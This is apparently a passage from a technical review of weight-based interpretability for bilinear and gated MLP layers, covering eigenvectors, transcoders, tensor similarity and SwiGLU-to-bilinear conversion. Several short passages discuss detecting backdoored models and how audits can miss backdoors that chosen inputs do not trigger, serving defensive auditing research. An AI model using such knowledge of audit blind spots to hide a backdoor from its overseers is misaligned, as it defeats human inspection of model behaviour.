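An eigenvector can have more than one meaning even when the output direction is good. Eigenvectors must be perpendicular, which can split or blend features, and the data can also encourage a single eigenvector to combine unrelated things. Pearce and colleagues give the example of an imaginary version of MNIST in which each digit occupies just one quarter of the image. They would expect eigenvectors that contain a separate pattern for each quarter.

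The algebra shows why. Suppose that two perpendicular features with strengths a₁ and a₂ should each raise the output. A layer could compute a₁² + a₂², which keeps them separate. But if the two never occur together, a₁a₂ is always zero, and then

(a₁ + a₂)² = a₁² + a₂².

One eigenvector can thus replace two on all the data the model receives. Combining the features takes one hidden unit instead of two and lowers the sum-of-squares weight penalty, used earlier to compare layers A and B, from 6 to about 4.8. Training could therefore favour a polysemantic eigenvector. The description would be wrong only for an input with both features. If each has strength 1, it gives 4 instead of 2.

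The polysemantic "swim" eigenvector may be an example, because stories rarely combine "love to" and putting on clothes in the same few words. Language contains a vast number of features that seldom occur together, so the problem should be more common there than in images of digits. A layer may also need few eigenvectors because each one combines several meanings, so a small number is not always a good sign.

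Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that an eigenvector is not guaranteed to have a single meaning, and they expect the fact that eigenvectors are perpendicular to cause more trouble when many eigenvalues are large. They treat eigenvectors as a starting point. In the earlier paper, they suggest combining eigenvectors with SAEs so that both the features and their interactions are sparse.

Bilinear autoencoders also require training on data. Dooms and colleagues trained theirs on the activations of Qwen 3.5. One version builds each component from a few squared projections along directions that need not be perpendicular. It reconstructed activations better than a version limited to one squared projection per component, and five dimensions were enough to describe most of its components well. When the researchers removed the limit on the number of projections, reconstruction improved again, but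 most components then needed nearly all the available dimensions, so simple quadratic components appeared only when the researchers required them.

### Replacing the layer with a learned dictionary

A third view makes the dispute over hidden units seem unnecessary. If researchers can replace any MLP with a dictionary of understandable features, they need not care whether its own hidden basis is privileged. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, developed this idea using transcoders. Whereas an SAE rebuilds the vector it receives, a transcoder receives an MLP's input and predicts its output. It does this with a much wider hidden layer, in which a penalty keeps most features inactive:

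f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), output = W_dec f + b_dec.

Transcoders offer some of the weight-based interpretability expected of bilinear layers, and they work on existing models. The direct effect of an earlier feature on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times the overlap between its output direction and the later feature's input direction. This overlap is computed from the transcoders' weights, so it is the same for every input. For example, researchers looked for tokens whose embeddings overlapped with one feature and could tell that it detects the endings of mainly Polish surnames.

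Dunefsky and colleagues found transcoder features about as interpretable as SAE features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable and one uninterpretable, against 38 and four for an SAE. Transcoders can also be better than SAEs at finding what an MLP writes. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLP output is, by design, a sum of a few known vectors. The transcoder's output directions had a 53% higher average cosine similarity to these vectors than the SAE's did. Pearce and colleagues' method might therefore work better with output directions from transcoders than from SAEs.

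The weakness of this view is that the readable weights belong to the transcoder, not the model. Pearce and colleagues object that transcoders depend on a dataset and may fail on unfamiliar inputs or miss some of the layer's nonlinear behaviour. The approximation can be poor even on ordinary text. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) discusses cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. When researchers replaced every MLP's output with the transcoder's reconstruction, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about half of the prompts. Corrections specific to a prompt can restore an exact match, but they are not part of the readable description.

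Methods that work on a model's own weights may also give sparser descriptions at a given accuracy, and not only in bilinear models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that VPD, a weight-decomposition method, gives a better trade-off between accuracy and sparsity than transcoders trained to imitate each layer. Part of the advantage may come from training VPD to match the whole model's predictions rather than individual layers.

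The hidden units also reappear in the dictionaries. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied 13 published transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, which all have gated layers. Many features each had almost the same input and output directions as a single hidden unit. These features were a minority of each dictionary, but they accounted for around half of the feature activations in late layers and few in early layers.

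The features that matched a hidden unit accounted for most of what the transcoders got right about the model's computation. In Gemma 3 4B, the researchers compared how the MLP and its transcoder respond to small changes in their input. The similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder and for the matching features alone, but about 0.05 for all the other features together. The matching features also recurred more reliably across training runs. When the researchers trained two transcoders with about 32,000 features from different random starts, roughly 9,800 features appeared in both, and 7,600 of those matched a hidden unit. With a million features, just under half of the shared features matched one.

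Removing the contributions of features that correspond to a known set of arithmetic units reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on addition from 94% to 31%.

Transcoders are still useful. They reconstructed the MLP's output more accurately than a small set of active hidden units did, and they represented specific two-word phrases far better. The text that most activated the best transcoder feature for each phrase contained that phrase 76% of the time, while the text that most activated the best hidden unit almost never did. Gemma represented "red" through three polysemantic units, and transcoder features that each combined two to four units gave a cleaner signal. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how much the model itself uses such extra features.

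So the hidden basis still matters in gated models even with a learned dictionary, because the dictionary's most reliable features are often hidden units. If a transcoder trained on a bilinear layer also recovered many hidden units, that would be evidence that features align with hidden units even without an activation function. If it recovered few, the result would be harder to interpret, because each transcoder feature applies a ReLU to one input projection, while a bilinear unit multiplies two projections. A dictionary whose features are themselves products would make the test fairer.

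## Does reading the weights survive depth?

The exact formula for a bilinear layer describes only that layer, and a language model has many. Pearce and colleagues explained each layer they studied in terms of that layer's input, but a complete explanation has to follow the computation back to the tokens.

### The formula grows with each layer

A bilinear layer's outputs are quadratic in its inputs, so a second bilinear layer, which multiplies those outputs, gives a function of degree 4. For example, if the first layer computes h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₃x₄, and the second computes h₁h₂, the output is x₁x₂x₃x₄. Each layer contains only pairwise interactions, but the network's output is zero unless all four inputs are non-zero.

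A third layer raises the degree to 8, and n layers raise it to 2ⁿ. A residual stream adds terms of lower degree but normally leaves the highest ones in place. The number of coefficients grows much faster than the degree. For a network with 512 inputs, the terms of the highest degree alone need this many:

| Bilinear layers | Degree | Coefficients per output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | about 131,000 |
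| 2 | 4 | about 2.9 billion |
| 3 | 8 | about 120 quadrillion |

A stack of bilinear layers therefore still has an exact formula, but after two or three layers nobody could write it out.

### A tree of eigenvectors

In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce and colleagues avoid writing out the polynomial by repeating the eigendecomposition at every layer. They start from an output direction, such as the one for the digit 6, and find the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix in the last layer. Each eigenvector is a direction in that layer's input, so it is also an output direction of the layer before. They then decompose each eigenvector's interaction matrix in that earlier layer, and continue back to the first layer.

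For two layers, the output along the chosen direction becomes

Σᵢ λᵢ(eᵢ·y)², where eᵢ·y = Σⱼ μᵢⱼ(gᵢⱼ·x)².

Here y is the first layer's output, the e's are the second layer's eigenvectors, and each eᵢ has its own set of first-layer eigenvectors gᵢⱼ with eigenvalues μᵢⱼ. The formula is exact, but it loses an advantage of the single-layer version, in which eigenvectors contribute separately. If a branch has two first-layer eigenvectors and the input has components p and q along them, then

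(μ₁p² + μ₂q²)² = μ₁²p⁴ + 2μ₁μ₂p²q² + μ₂²q⁴,

and the middle term mixes the two.

The bigger problem is size, because a network of width d with n layers has dⁿ first-layer eigenvectors for every output direction. That is 90,000 per digit for a two-layer image classifier of width 300, and about 18 quadrillion per output direction for six layers of width 512. A researcher could keep only the largest eigenvalues at each step. Keeping two would leave 64 branches after six layers, and keeping ten would leave a million. But the errors from dropping eigenvectors in one layer enter the products in the next, and two eigenvectors left much unexplained even within a single layer. Pearce and colleagues regard the tree as a theoretical tool for small networks made only of MLPs, and doubt that it will scale without improvements.

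Pearce and colleagues tried reading the weights of a two-layer MNIST classifier. For most digits, the second layer had one large positive eigenvalue and one large negative one, so two branches mattered most. For the digit 6, the branch that raises the score combined sharp lines typical of a 6, with positive first-layer eigenvalues, and vague shapes of other digits, with negative ones. The branch that lowers the score reversed this, with sharp lines from other digits and a vague 6. Pearce and colleagues suggest that this helps the model reject near misses. An image that only roughly resembles a 6 matches the vague 6 in the branch that lowers the score, but doesn't match the sharp lines in the other branch well enough to compensate.

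The pictures are still recognisable at this depth, but they are harder to use. Because the second layer squares the sum of a branch's contributions, the same first-layer pattern can raise or lower the score depending on what else is in the image. In a single layer, the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether a pattern raises or lowers the score, whatever else the image contains.

### Attention and normalisation

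The tree also requires every step in the network to be bilinear, but standard attention and normalisation in a transformer are not. Standard attention uses the softmax function, which takes the exponential of each attention score and divides by the sum so that the weights add up to 1. Normalisation divides the residual-stream vector by a measure of its size before a layer reads it. Exponentials, square roots and division are not polynomial operations, so a transformer that uses them cannot be described by a finite list of polynomial coefficients. The language models that Pearce and colleagues studied layer by layer were ordinary transformers except for their bilinear MLPs.

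One response is to replace attention as well. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues describe bilinear attention, which calculates two scores for each pair of tokens and multiplies them, without a softmax. Each score multiplies information from two tokens, so it has degree 2. The product of the two scores has degree 4, and multiplying it by the information to be moved gives degree 5. A bilinear MLP after the attention layer doubles this to 10. Six such blocks in sequence would have degree one million, so making a transformer polynomial doesn't by itself make it readable.

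Replacing softmax seems to reduce performance only slightly. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained four language models of about 500 million parameters on web text, pairing a bilinear or SwiGLU MLP with softmax or bilinear attention. The choice of MLP made almost no difference, and the fully bilinear model needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. However, bilinear attention added about 10% more parameters, and in smaller models the bilinear versions did much worse, perhaps because the training settings had been tuned for softmax at that size. Riggs estimates that the true difference is between 15% worse and 10% better.

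These models are not polynomial throughout, because Riggs normalised the vectors that determine the attention scores. The post reports how well the models perform but not what they compute. In a reply to a comment, Riggs also predicts that separating such a transformer into terms by degree would fail, because the number of terms grows exponentially.

### Simplifying a whole stack of layers

Most of those terms might not matter. In *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025) look for simplifications that appear only when one considers all the layers together. Their χ-nets are stacks of bilinear layers with a constant 1 appended to each layer's input, which lets the network also use terms of lower degree. The networks normalise by dividing by a single average size, which is fixed after training and can be absorbed into a neighbouring weight matrix.

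Their algorithm first works upwards from the input, rewriting each layer so that its outputs are perpendicular and equally scaled, and moving the remainder into the next layer. It then ranks the directions at each connection between layers by how much they contribute to the whole network's coefficients, so researchers can remove the lowest-ranked ones. The computation is proportional to the number of layers, so it doesn't grow as fast with depth as the eigenvector tree. However, it also grows with the fourth power of the width, so each layer would take about 65,000 times as much computation at a width of 4,096 as at 256.

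Dooms and colleagues tested this on a three-layer χ-net of width 256 that classifies photographs of house numbers (the SVHN dataset) with about 85% accuracy. They could remove about 70% of the directions between layers without losing accuracy, and about 90% with a small loss. They also estimated how many directions each connection effectively uses, and compared these estimates with those from ordinary singular value decomposition, which misses structure that spans several layers.

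| Connection | Singular value decomposition | Whole-network method |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding to layer 1 | 83.4 | 2.1 |
| Layer 1 to layer 2 | 165.9 | 3.3 |
| Layer 2 to layer 3 | 100.5 | 13.3 |
| Layer 3 to output | 229.2 | 5.7 |

A layer can therefore look complicated on its own even when the rest of the network uses only a few of its directions. This is a strong argument against studying bilinear layers in isolation, as most work on language models has done.

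The simplified network was nearly linear for most of its depth. In the first two layers, interactions with the constant 1 made up about 90% of the size of the interaction matrices, and multiplying a feature by 1 is a linear operation. The researchers could therefore trace the top eigenvector for each digit in the last layer back to the image as if the earlier layers were linear. The resulting pictures look like typical digits, but they don't fully explain the model's classifications. For one 3 that resembled a 9, the largest positive contribution came from a feature for 9, and the model got the answer right only because many small negative contributions lowered the score for 9.

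How much this says about deep networks depends on how much the network used its depth, and the accuracy figures suggest it used little:

| Layers | χ-net | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83.8% | 85.7% |
| 2 | 84.2% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 87.3% |
| 4 | 86.5% | 88.0% |

Two extra layers improved on the one-layer χ-net by only 1.6 points. The experiment shows that reading the weights can reveal when a deep network is doing something simple, but not that it can explain a network whose layers build on each other in complicated ways. Dooms and colleagues expect deeper models to be harder to interpret.

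The algorithm also has an error guarantee for the whole network, which the eigendecomposition of a single layer can't provide. The relative error in the network's coefficients stays below ε if the algorithm limits the share of squared size it removes at each connection to ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1), where L is the number of layers. The denominator is 15 for three layers but about 2 billion for 30, so in a deep network the algorithm could remove almost nothing while keeping the guarantee. The guarantee covers only the coefficients, and Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work.

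### Comparing two networks without their hidden units

Researchers can use the same algebra to check whether two networks compute the same function, without working out what that function is. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues call their measure tensor similarity. In its simplest form, it is the cosine similarity between two long vectors, each containing all of one network's coefficients, and it ranges from −1 to 1.

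For a deep network these vectors are far too long to write down, but their inner product can be built up layer by layer. The calculation keeps a table G of the overlaps between every coordinate in network A and every coordinate in network B. At the input, both networks read the same coordinates, so G is the identity matrix. For a hidden unit a in A with rows w and v, and a hidden unit b in B with rows w′ and v′, the overlap is

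Eₐb = ½[(wᵀGw′)(vᵀGv′) + (wᵀGv′)(vᵀGw′)].

The next layer's table is then PEP′ᵀ, where P and P′ are the two down-projections. After the last layer, the diagonal entries of the table add up to the inner product, S(A,B). The similarity is

S(A,B) / √(S(A,A) · S(B,B)).

The largest object needed at any point is a table of hidden units against hidden units, whatever the degree of the polynomial.

Layers A and B from the earlier example, which compute the same outputs from different hidden units, make a good test. A's units are x₁² and x₂², and B's are x₁² and (x₁ + x₂)(x₁ − x₂). Comparing A's units with B's gives

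E = [[1, 1], [0, −1]],

and multiplying by the two down-projections gives [[2, 0], [0, 2]], so S(A,B) = 4. Comparing each layer with itself also gives 4, and the similarity is 4/√(4 · 4) = 1. If one instead lines up the entries of the weight matrices and calculates their cosine similarity, the result is only 0.20. The hidden units serve as a means of calculation here, and the answer doesn't depend on which ones the network has.

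For a single bilinear layer, a similarity of 1 means exactly that the two networks compute the same function, apart from a positive scaling factor. But for deeper networks, a full comparison would have to treat all rearrangements of the input copies as equivalent. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that this would take too much computation, so they allow for rearrangements only within each layer.

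The layer-by-layer similarity can be 0 even when two networks compute the same function. Suppose network A computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄ in its first layer, and network B computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. In both, the second layer multiplies the two results, so both output x₁x₂x₃x₄. But every first-layer overlap between A and B is zero, so their similarity is 0. A score of 1 still guarantees that the functions match, but a low score between two deep networks may mean only that they group their inputs differently.

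### What the comparisons detected

Most of the experiments used networks with one bilinear layer, where this problem doesn't arise. In one experiment, the researchers trained a network with 64 hidden units to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Such networks often memorise the training examples first, and their accuracy on new examples jumps from chance to perfect only later, a delay known as grokking. When the researchers compared versions of the network saved during training, they found three groups of similar versions, which corresponded to the untrained network, the memorising one and the final solution. The function the network computed kept changing well after the jump in accuracy.

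In another experiment, they trained a house-number classifier on the digits 0 to 4 and then added one digit at a time up to 9. They then removed the 9s for a while and brought them back. The part of the weight tensor responsible for 9, which had also helped to reveal the black-diamond backdoor, was similar in all the versions that had not seen 9s recently, including those trained before the first 9. It was almost unrelated to the same part in the versions that had. Comparing the classifiers' outputs directly showed this difference much less clearly.

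They also trained a second classifier from a different random start and measured how its coefficients changed between before and after it learned 9. The first classifier's similarity to this change rose when the 9s were added and fell when they were removed, although there is no reason for the two networks' hidden units to match.

The only language model in the study is very small, with two layers of bilinear attention, no MLPs and 2.9 million parameters, about 2.1 million of which only convert tokens to and from vectors. It applies one scaling factor, calculated from the first token, just before the output, instead of normalising at every layer. The researchers trained it on about 4 billion tokens and compared 101 versions saved along the way. Tensor similarity divided training into clear phases with sharp transitions, while the other measures mostly did little more than separate the earliest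 versions from the rest. All the versions come from one training run, so they are less likely than two separately trained networks to group their inputs differently.

Although the comparison uses no data, it still has to decide how much each kind of input counts. The version used in the experiments corresponds to the average agreement between the networks' outputs on random inputs drawn from a normal distribution. For two quadratic functions with matrices Q and R, this average is

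2 tr(QR) + tr(Q) tr(R),

where tr adds up the diagonal entries. Real inputs are not distributed like this. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues checked how much it matters by training small networks to find the second-largest of four numbers under nine input distributions. The correlation between tensor similarity and the similarity of actual outputs was above 0.9 for eight of them. It was only 0.61 for the ninth, in which one of the numbers was always −10, so many of the weights had no effect on the answer.

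The reverse problem could matter more for safety. A backdoor that affects only a tiny share of possible inputs may hardly change the average, so a similarity of 0.99 would not rule one out, and only a score of exactly 1 does.

### Checking a network is different from understanding it

Tensor similarity can confirm that two networks compute the same function even if nobody knows what that function is. For example, a network compared with an exact copy of itself gets a perfect score, but the score doesn't explain what the network computes.

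In the addition experiment, the similarity scores revealed only when the function changed. Neel Nanda and colleagues had established in 2023 that networks solve this task using waves of particular frequencies. Without that work, a researcher would have seen three blocks and known only that something had been reorganised twice. In the language model, the scores mark transitions without identifying what the model learned at each one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that they demonstrate detecting changes more thoroughly than tracing them to particular components.

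If a candidate explanation can be written as a smaller polynomial network, such as a χ-net with most of its directions removed, a researcher can check it by measuring its similarity to the original network, without choosing a test set. The original must also be polynomial, and the researcher has to find the explanation some other way.

### Quadratic features in ordinary models

Bilinear autoencoders do not require the model itself to be polynomial. Researchers fit them to the activations of an existing model, which can use softmax and normalisation. An ordinary SAE reconstructs an activation vector x, while a bilinear autoencoder reconstructs the matrix of all products of two coordinates of x. Each of its features is a quadratic function of x.

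For a vector with 1,024 coordinates the table has about a million entries, but Dooms and Gauderis calculate the squared error without building it:

fᵀKf − 2fᵀf + |x|⁴.

f holds the feature values and K holds the overlaps between features. The overlaps are calculated from the weights in much the same way as those between hidden units in tensor similarity. This allows whole autoencoders to be compared exactly, and two trained from different random starts were more than 99% similar.

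Quadratic features can describe shapes that a single direction can't. In a small Qwen model, Dooms and Gauderis found a group of features that arranged the first digits of years in a circle. Roughly half of the 50 or so candidates they inspected showed some structure beyond straight lines. In a newer Qwen model, Dooms and colleagues (2026) found a feature that placed the word "drug" between common addictions such as coffee, smoking and alcohol.

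These autoencoders describe the activations at one point in a model but not how the weights produced them, so they leave the problem of depth unsolved. Dooms and Gauderis propose linking autoencoder features across successive layers to trace how a model builds them up, but they leave this to future work. The 2026 study did not test whether removing a feature changes the model's behaviour, and also leaves this to future work.

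The largest model for each kind of result shows how far the evidence falls short of a whole language model:

| Result | Largest model | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic features fitted to activations | Qwen 3.5, 800 million parameters | One layer at a time |
| Bilinear MLP weights analysed | 335 million parameters | One layer |
| Whole networks compared from their weights | Language model, 2.9 million parameters | Two attention layers |
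| Whole network simplified and interpreted | House-number classifier of width 256 | Three MLP layers |

Neither whole-network result covers a full transformer, because the χ-net has no attention and the language model has no MLPs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues suggest adding bilinear MLPs to their analysis as a next step.

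## Do the results carry over to SwiGLU and GeGLU?

Most open-weight language models use SwiGLU or GeGLU layers, so methods for interpreting bilinear weights would be far more useful if they also worked on those layers. Gated and bilinear layers differ only in the activation function, so several researchers have looked for ways to convert gated layers into bilinear ones, or to approximate them closely enough for the bilinear algebra to be useful.

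### A bilinear unit with a switch

Since SiLU(z) = z · sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU unit with rows w and v has the value

(w·x) SiLU(v·x) = (w·x)(v·x) · s, where s = sigmoid(v·x).

This is the value of a bilinear unit multiplied by a switch s, which lies between 0 and 1. A GeGLU unit has the same form, but its switch is Φ(v·x), which moves from 0 to 1 more sharply:

| Gate input v·x | SwiGLU switch | GeGLU switch |
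|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.00003 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.99997 |

If the switches never moved, the layer would be bilinear. Because they depend on the input, the interaction matrix for an output direction u does too:

Q(x) = Σₐ cₐ s(vₐ·x) · ½(wₐvₐᵀ + vₐwₐᵀ).

The output along u still equals xᵀQ(x)x, but the matrix Q(x) depends on the input. Suppose a layer adds two units with values x₁² · s(x₁) and x₂² · s(x₂). For the input (4, −4), the diagonal entries of Q are 0.982 and 0.018, so almost all of the output comes from the first coordinate. For (−4, 4), almost all of it comes from the second. The bilinear version has the same matrix for both inputs, with 1 in both diagonal entries.

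The switches also make the hidden axes matter more. Since x₁² + x₂² = ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)², a bilinear layer can compute this sum from either of two pairs of units. With SiLU, the two pairs give different results for the input (4, −4):

| Each unit multiplies this projection by itself | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 16 + 16 = 32 | 15.7 + 0.3 = 16 |
| (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and (x₁ − x₂)/√2 | 0 + 32 = 32 | 0 + 31.9 = 31.9 |

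In a bilinear layer, a group of units with the same down-projection column has no privileged basis. Adding SiLU gives the group a privileged basis because SiLU acts on each unit's gate input separately. Units with the same gate row v are an exception. Together they act as an ordinary linear layer multiplied by SiLU(v·x), so their axes are arbitrary.

Part of a gated layer is nevertheless exactly bilinear. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* uses the identity

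SiLU(z) = z/2 + (z/2) tanh(z/2).

The first term is half the value of a bilinear unit, and the second changes sign when x does. Averaging a SwiGLU layer's outputs for x and −x therefore cancels the second term and leaves exactly half the output of the bilinear layer with the same weights. In the example, both (4, −4) and (−4, 4) give 16, which is half of 32. Averaging a GeGLU layer's outputs in the same way also leaves half the bilinear output.

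The weight tensor thus describes half of the layer's behaviour for every input, but the other half is rarely negligible. For a single unit, the size of this other half relative to the bilinear half is tanh(|v·x|/2), which is 46% when the gate input is 1 or −1 and 96% when it is 4 or −4. The unit switches on and off because the two halves add to nearly twice the bilinear half when the gate input is 4 and nearly cancel when it is −4.

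### Recovering the units from the outputs

In their cryptanalytic study, Shi and Fu used these properties to recover a gated layer's units from its outputs. They assumed an attacker who can feed any vector into one isolated layer and see the result, but can't see the weights or hidden values.

Their method starts from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the output curves around a given input. For a SwiGLU layer's output along u, it is

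H(x) = Σₐ cₐ [SiLU″(vₐ·x)(wₐ·x) vₐvₐᵀ + SiLU′(vₐ·x)(vₐwₐᵀ + wₐvₐᵀ)].

In a bilinear layer, the first term vanishes and SiLU′ becomes 1. The Hessian is then 2Q everywhere, so measuring it at more inputs gives no new information. In a SwiGLU layer, the first term contains only the gate row, and its size varies with the input. Shi and Fu compared Hessians at many inputs to find candidates for the gate rows, then used outputs at x and −x to work out the remaining weights and the sign of each gate row.

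The method worked well with high-precision arithmetic. For six layers of a Qwen model, the median error of the reconstructed outputs on new inputs was below 0.001%, although the researchers reconstructed only 128 of the output coordinates. In a test on a Llama layer restricted to 256 input coordinates, they found all 8,192 gate directions. With the lower-precision arithmetic that models normally use, median errors rose to between 0.3% and 4.6%, and no experiment reproduced every stored weight.

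Interpretability researchers don't need such an attack, because they can download the weights of these models. The attack is relevant because it shows that a gated layer's hidden units are a property of the function the layer computes, and that one can find them in practice. Like the uniqueness theorems for bilinear layers, it doesn't show that the units are meaningful.

Researchers can also read some of a gated unit's behaviour from its weights. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) sorts units into six classes according to the angles between the gate row, the other input row and the down-projection column. A "depletion" unit, for instance, removes the direction of its gate row from the residual stream. *Reader–Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) reports that training also shapes which input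 weights share a unit with which output weights. In the most strongly coupled pairs, the output weights point against the input weights. These analyses need no text and work without a bilinear layer, but they describe units separately and don't combine them into one matrix.

### Closed gates still contribute

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that researchers cannot treat large groups of units as off and ignore them just because their switches are near zero. They call a gate closed when v·x is zero or negative, which was true of 62% to 83% of gates at a typical token in the ten gated models they studied. SiLU is slightly negative in this range, with a minimum of −0.28, so a closed unit still adds a small negative multiple of w·x.

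In many units, the down-projection column points roughly along w. Such a unit strengthens the direction it reads when its gate is open and slightly weakens it when the gate is closed. One closed unit has little effect, but a layer has thousands of them, and their effects can add up.

Neighbouring layers partly cancel each other's contributions to the residual stream. Patrawala and colleagues suggested in 2025 that each layer removes incorrect features added by the one before. But Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that layers cancel harmful and helpful contributions about equally, and that most of this cancellation comes from closed units. In one test, they set the negative activation values to zero in a single MLP of Llama-3.2-1B. The average cosine similarity between that layer's contribution and the previous layer's rose from −0.222 to 0.032, so the cancellation disappeared.

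This complicates the argument that gates keep circuits small. An attribution method will usually leave out each closed unit because its value is small, even though the closed units together have a measurable effect. Arora and colleagues replace each excluded unit with its average, which preserves the group's average contribution but not its response to a particular input.

Closed gates also seem to help training. Dam and Gopalakrishnan trained models of about 60 million parameters with and without the negative values. The models without them needed 8.7 billion tokens to reach the loss that the ordinary models reached after 5.7 billion.

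Unlike SwiGLU and GeGLU, a bilinear layer doesn't shrink a unit's value when v·x is negative. Removing the activation function therefore turns thousands of small contributions into large ones, and a model needs more training to adjust.

### Fine-tuning the gate away

Pearce and colleagues tried this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a SwiGLU model that its developers had trained on 3 trillion tokens. They replaced SiLU with a version that has an adjustable parameter β:

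Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(βz).

With β = 1 this is SiLU, and β = 1.7 gives a close approximation to GELU. Lowering β makes the switch less responsive:

| β | Switch at z = −4 | Switch at z = 0 | Switch at z = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.5 | 0.982 |
| 0.5 | 0.119 | 0.5 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

*Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) notes that at β = 0 the activation function is z/2 for every input z. The layer's output is therefore half that of a bilinear layer, and doubling the down-projection makes the two equal.

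Pearce and colleagues lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained for another 280 million. The web text differed from TinyLlama's original training data, so they also trained a control model on the same text without changing β. After 400 million tokens, the converted model's loss was about 0.05 higher than the control's, or roughly 5% higher in perplexity. The gap was still shrinking when training stopped.

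The conversion took about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training, on a single GPU. The researchers tried only one schedule in this experiment and expected a better schedule or longer training to reduce the gap. But they converted only one model, which is small by current standards, and the loss doesn't show whether particular abilities worsened more than the average.

### Does the converted model explain the original?

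This question matters to a researcher who studies a bilinear copy to understand the original model, but not to a developer who deploys the converted model, because people then use the bilinear model itself.

Similar loss is weak evidence that two models work in the same way. Fine-tuning optimizes only the predictions, so it need not preserve the original model's intermediate steps. Most gates are closed at any given token, so the conversion also substantially changes the values of most hidden units before training compensates.

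An earlier experiment gives another reason for doubt. *Weight-based Decomposition*, by Pearce and colleagues, compared lowering β gradually with setting it to 0 at the start, also in TinyLlama, and both runs ended at the same loss. Setting β to 0 at the start disrupts the model's computations far more, so the model evidently doesn't need to preserve them along the way to reach that loss. The two converted models may still have been similar internally, but the paper reports only their losses.

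Tensor similarity can't provide an exact comparison of the original network and its copy, because it requires both to be polynomial and the original isn't. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say there doesn't appear to be a practical similarity measure for ordinary networks that needs no data and ignores irrelevant differences between weights. Researchers would therefore have to compare the two networks on chosen inputs, which could miss a backdoor that those inputs don't trigger. An auditor who studied only the copy could also miss a backdoor in the original that fine-tuning had removed from the copy.

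A more direct test would check whether explanations of one model hold for the other. Researchers could, for example, find the main eigenvectors for a prediction in the converted model, remove the corresponding input directions in the original, and see whether its prediction changes as expected. Because conversion doesn't renumber the units, they could also check whether units with a known role keep that role after conversion. Pearce and colleagues did neither with TinyLlama, and their analyses of language-model weights all used models that were bilinear from the start.

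### The cost of training with bilinear layers

Training a bilinear model from scratch avoids the problem of explaining one model through another, but only if developers accept the cost. Pearce and colleagues measured it with six-layer models of about 30 million parameters, trained on the TinyStories dataset. They compared bilinear layers with SwiGLU and ReGLU, a gated layer whose activation function is ReLU:

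| Comparison | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss at equal data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Loss at equal training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data. The difference almost vanished at equal training time because each bilinear training step was faster, but the researchers note that more efficient software for the activation functions could restore SwiGLU's advantage. A developer who is short of data would also care more about the 6% difference than about training time.

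Results are similar in larger models. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, the choice between a bilinear MLP and SwiGLU made almost no difference at about 500 million parameters. Those models appear to be the largest language models trained from scratch with bilinear layers and publicly compared with SwiGLU. The largest bilinear model of any kind appears to be the converted TinyLlama, at 1.1 billion parameters.

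Small differences can grow with scale. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with a squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters that keep their internal vectors at a fixed length. SwiGLU's advantage grew with model size and reached 1% of the training loss, which the study estimates could speed up pretraining by 20% to 25%, although SwiGLU was up to 5% slower to run. A squared ReLU layer isn't bilinear, since it has only one input projection and outputs zero for negative inputs, so the comparison doesn't predict how bilinear layers would perform at this size. But it shows why results at 500 million parameters can't settle that question.

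There is also reason to expect the gap to stay small. In Lyu and colleagues' theory, gated layers train faster because they multiply by a second linear projection, which bilinear layers also do. But they derived this for ReGLU, not for bilinear layers.

The exact shape of the gate may also matter little. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) tests MemGLU, whose gate doesn't grow without limit for large positive inputs as SwiGLU's does. Its final loss was 0.11% lower than SwiGLU's at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. Models of this size can evidently adapt to quite different gates, though MemGLU, unlike a bilinear layer, still has one.

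### Approximating the layer with a quadratic function

In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Belrose and Rigg (2025) calculate the polynomial that best matches a trained layer, rather than changing the model. If the polynomial is quadratic, they can decompose it into eigenvectors as they would a bilinear layer.

The polynomial that best approximates a SwiGLU or GeGLU layer depends on the distribution of inputs. Belrose and Rigg assume a Gaussian distribution with a known mean and covariance. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with that mean and covariance, so it adds as few further assumptions as possible. It also simplifies the mathematics. Finding the polynomial with the smallest average squared error requires averages such as that of SiLU(v·x)(w·x)xⱼ, which reduce to integrals over a single variable when the inputs are Gaussian. These integrals have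 exact formulas for ReLU and GELU and are easy to compute numerically for other activation functions.

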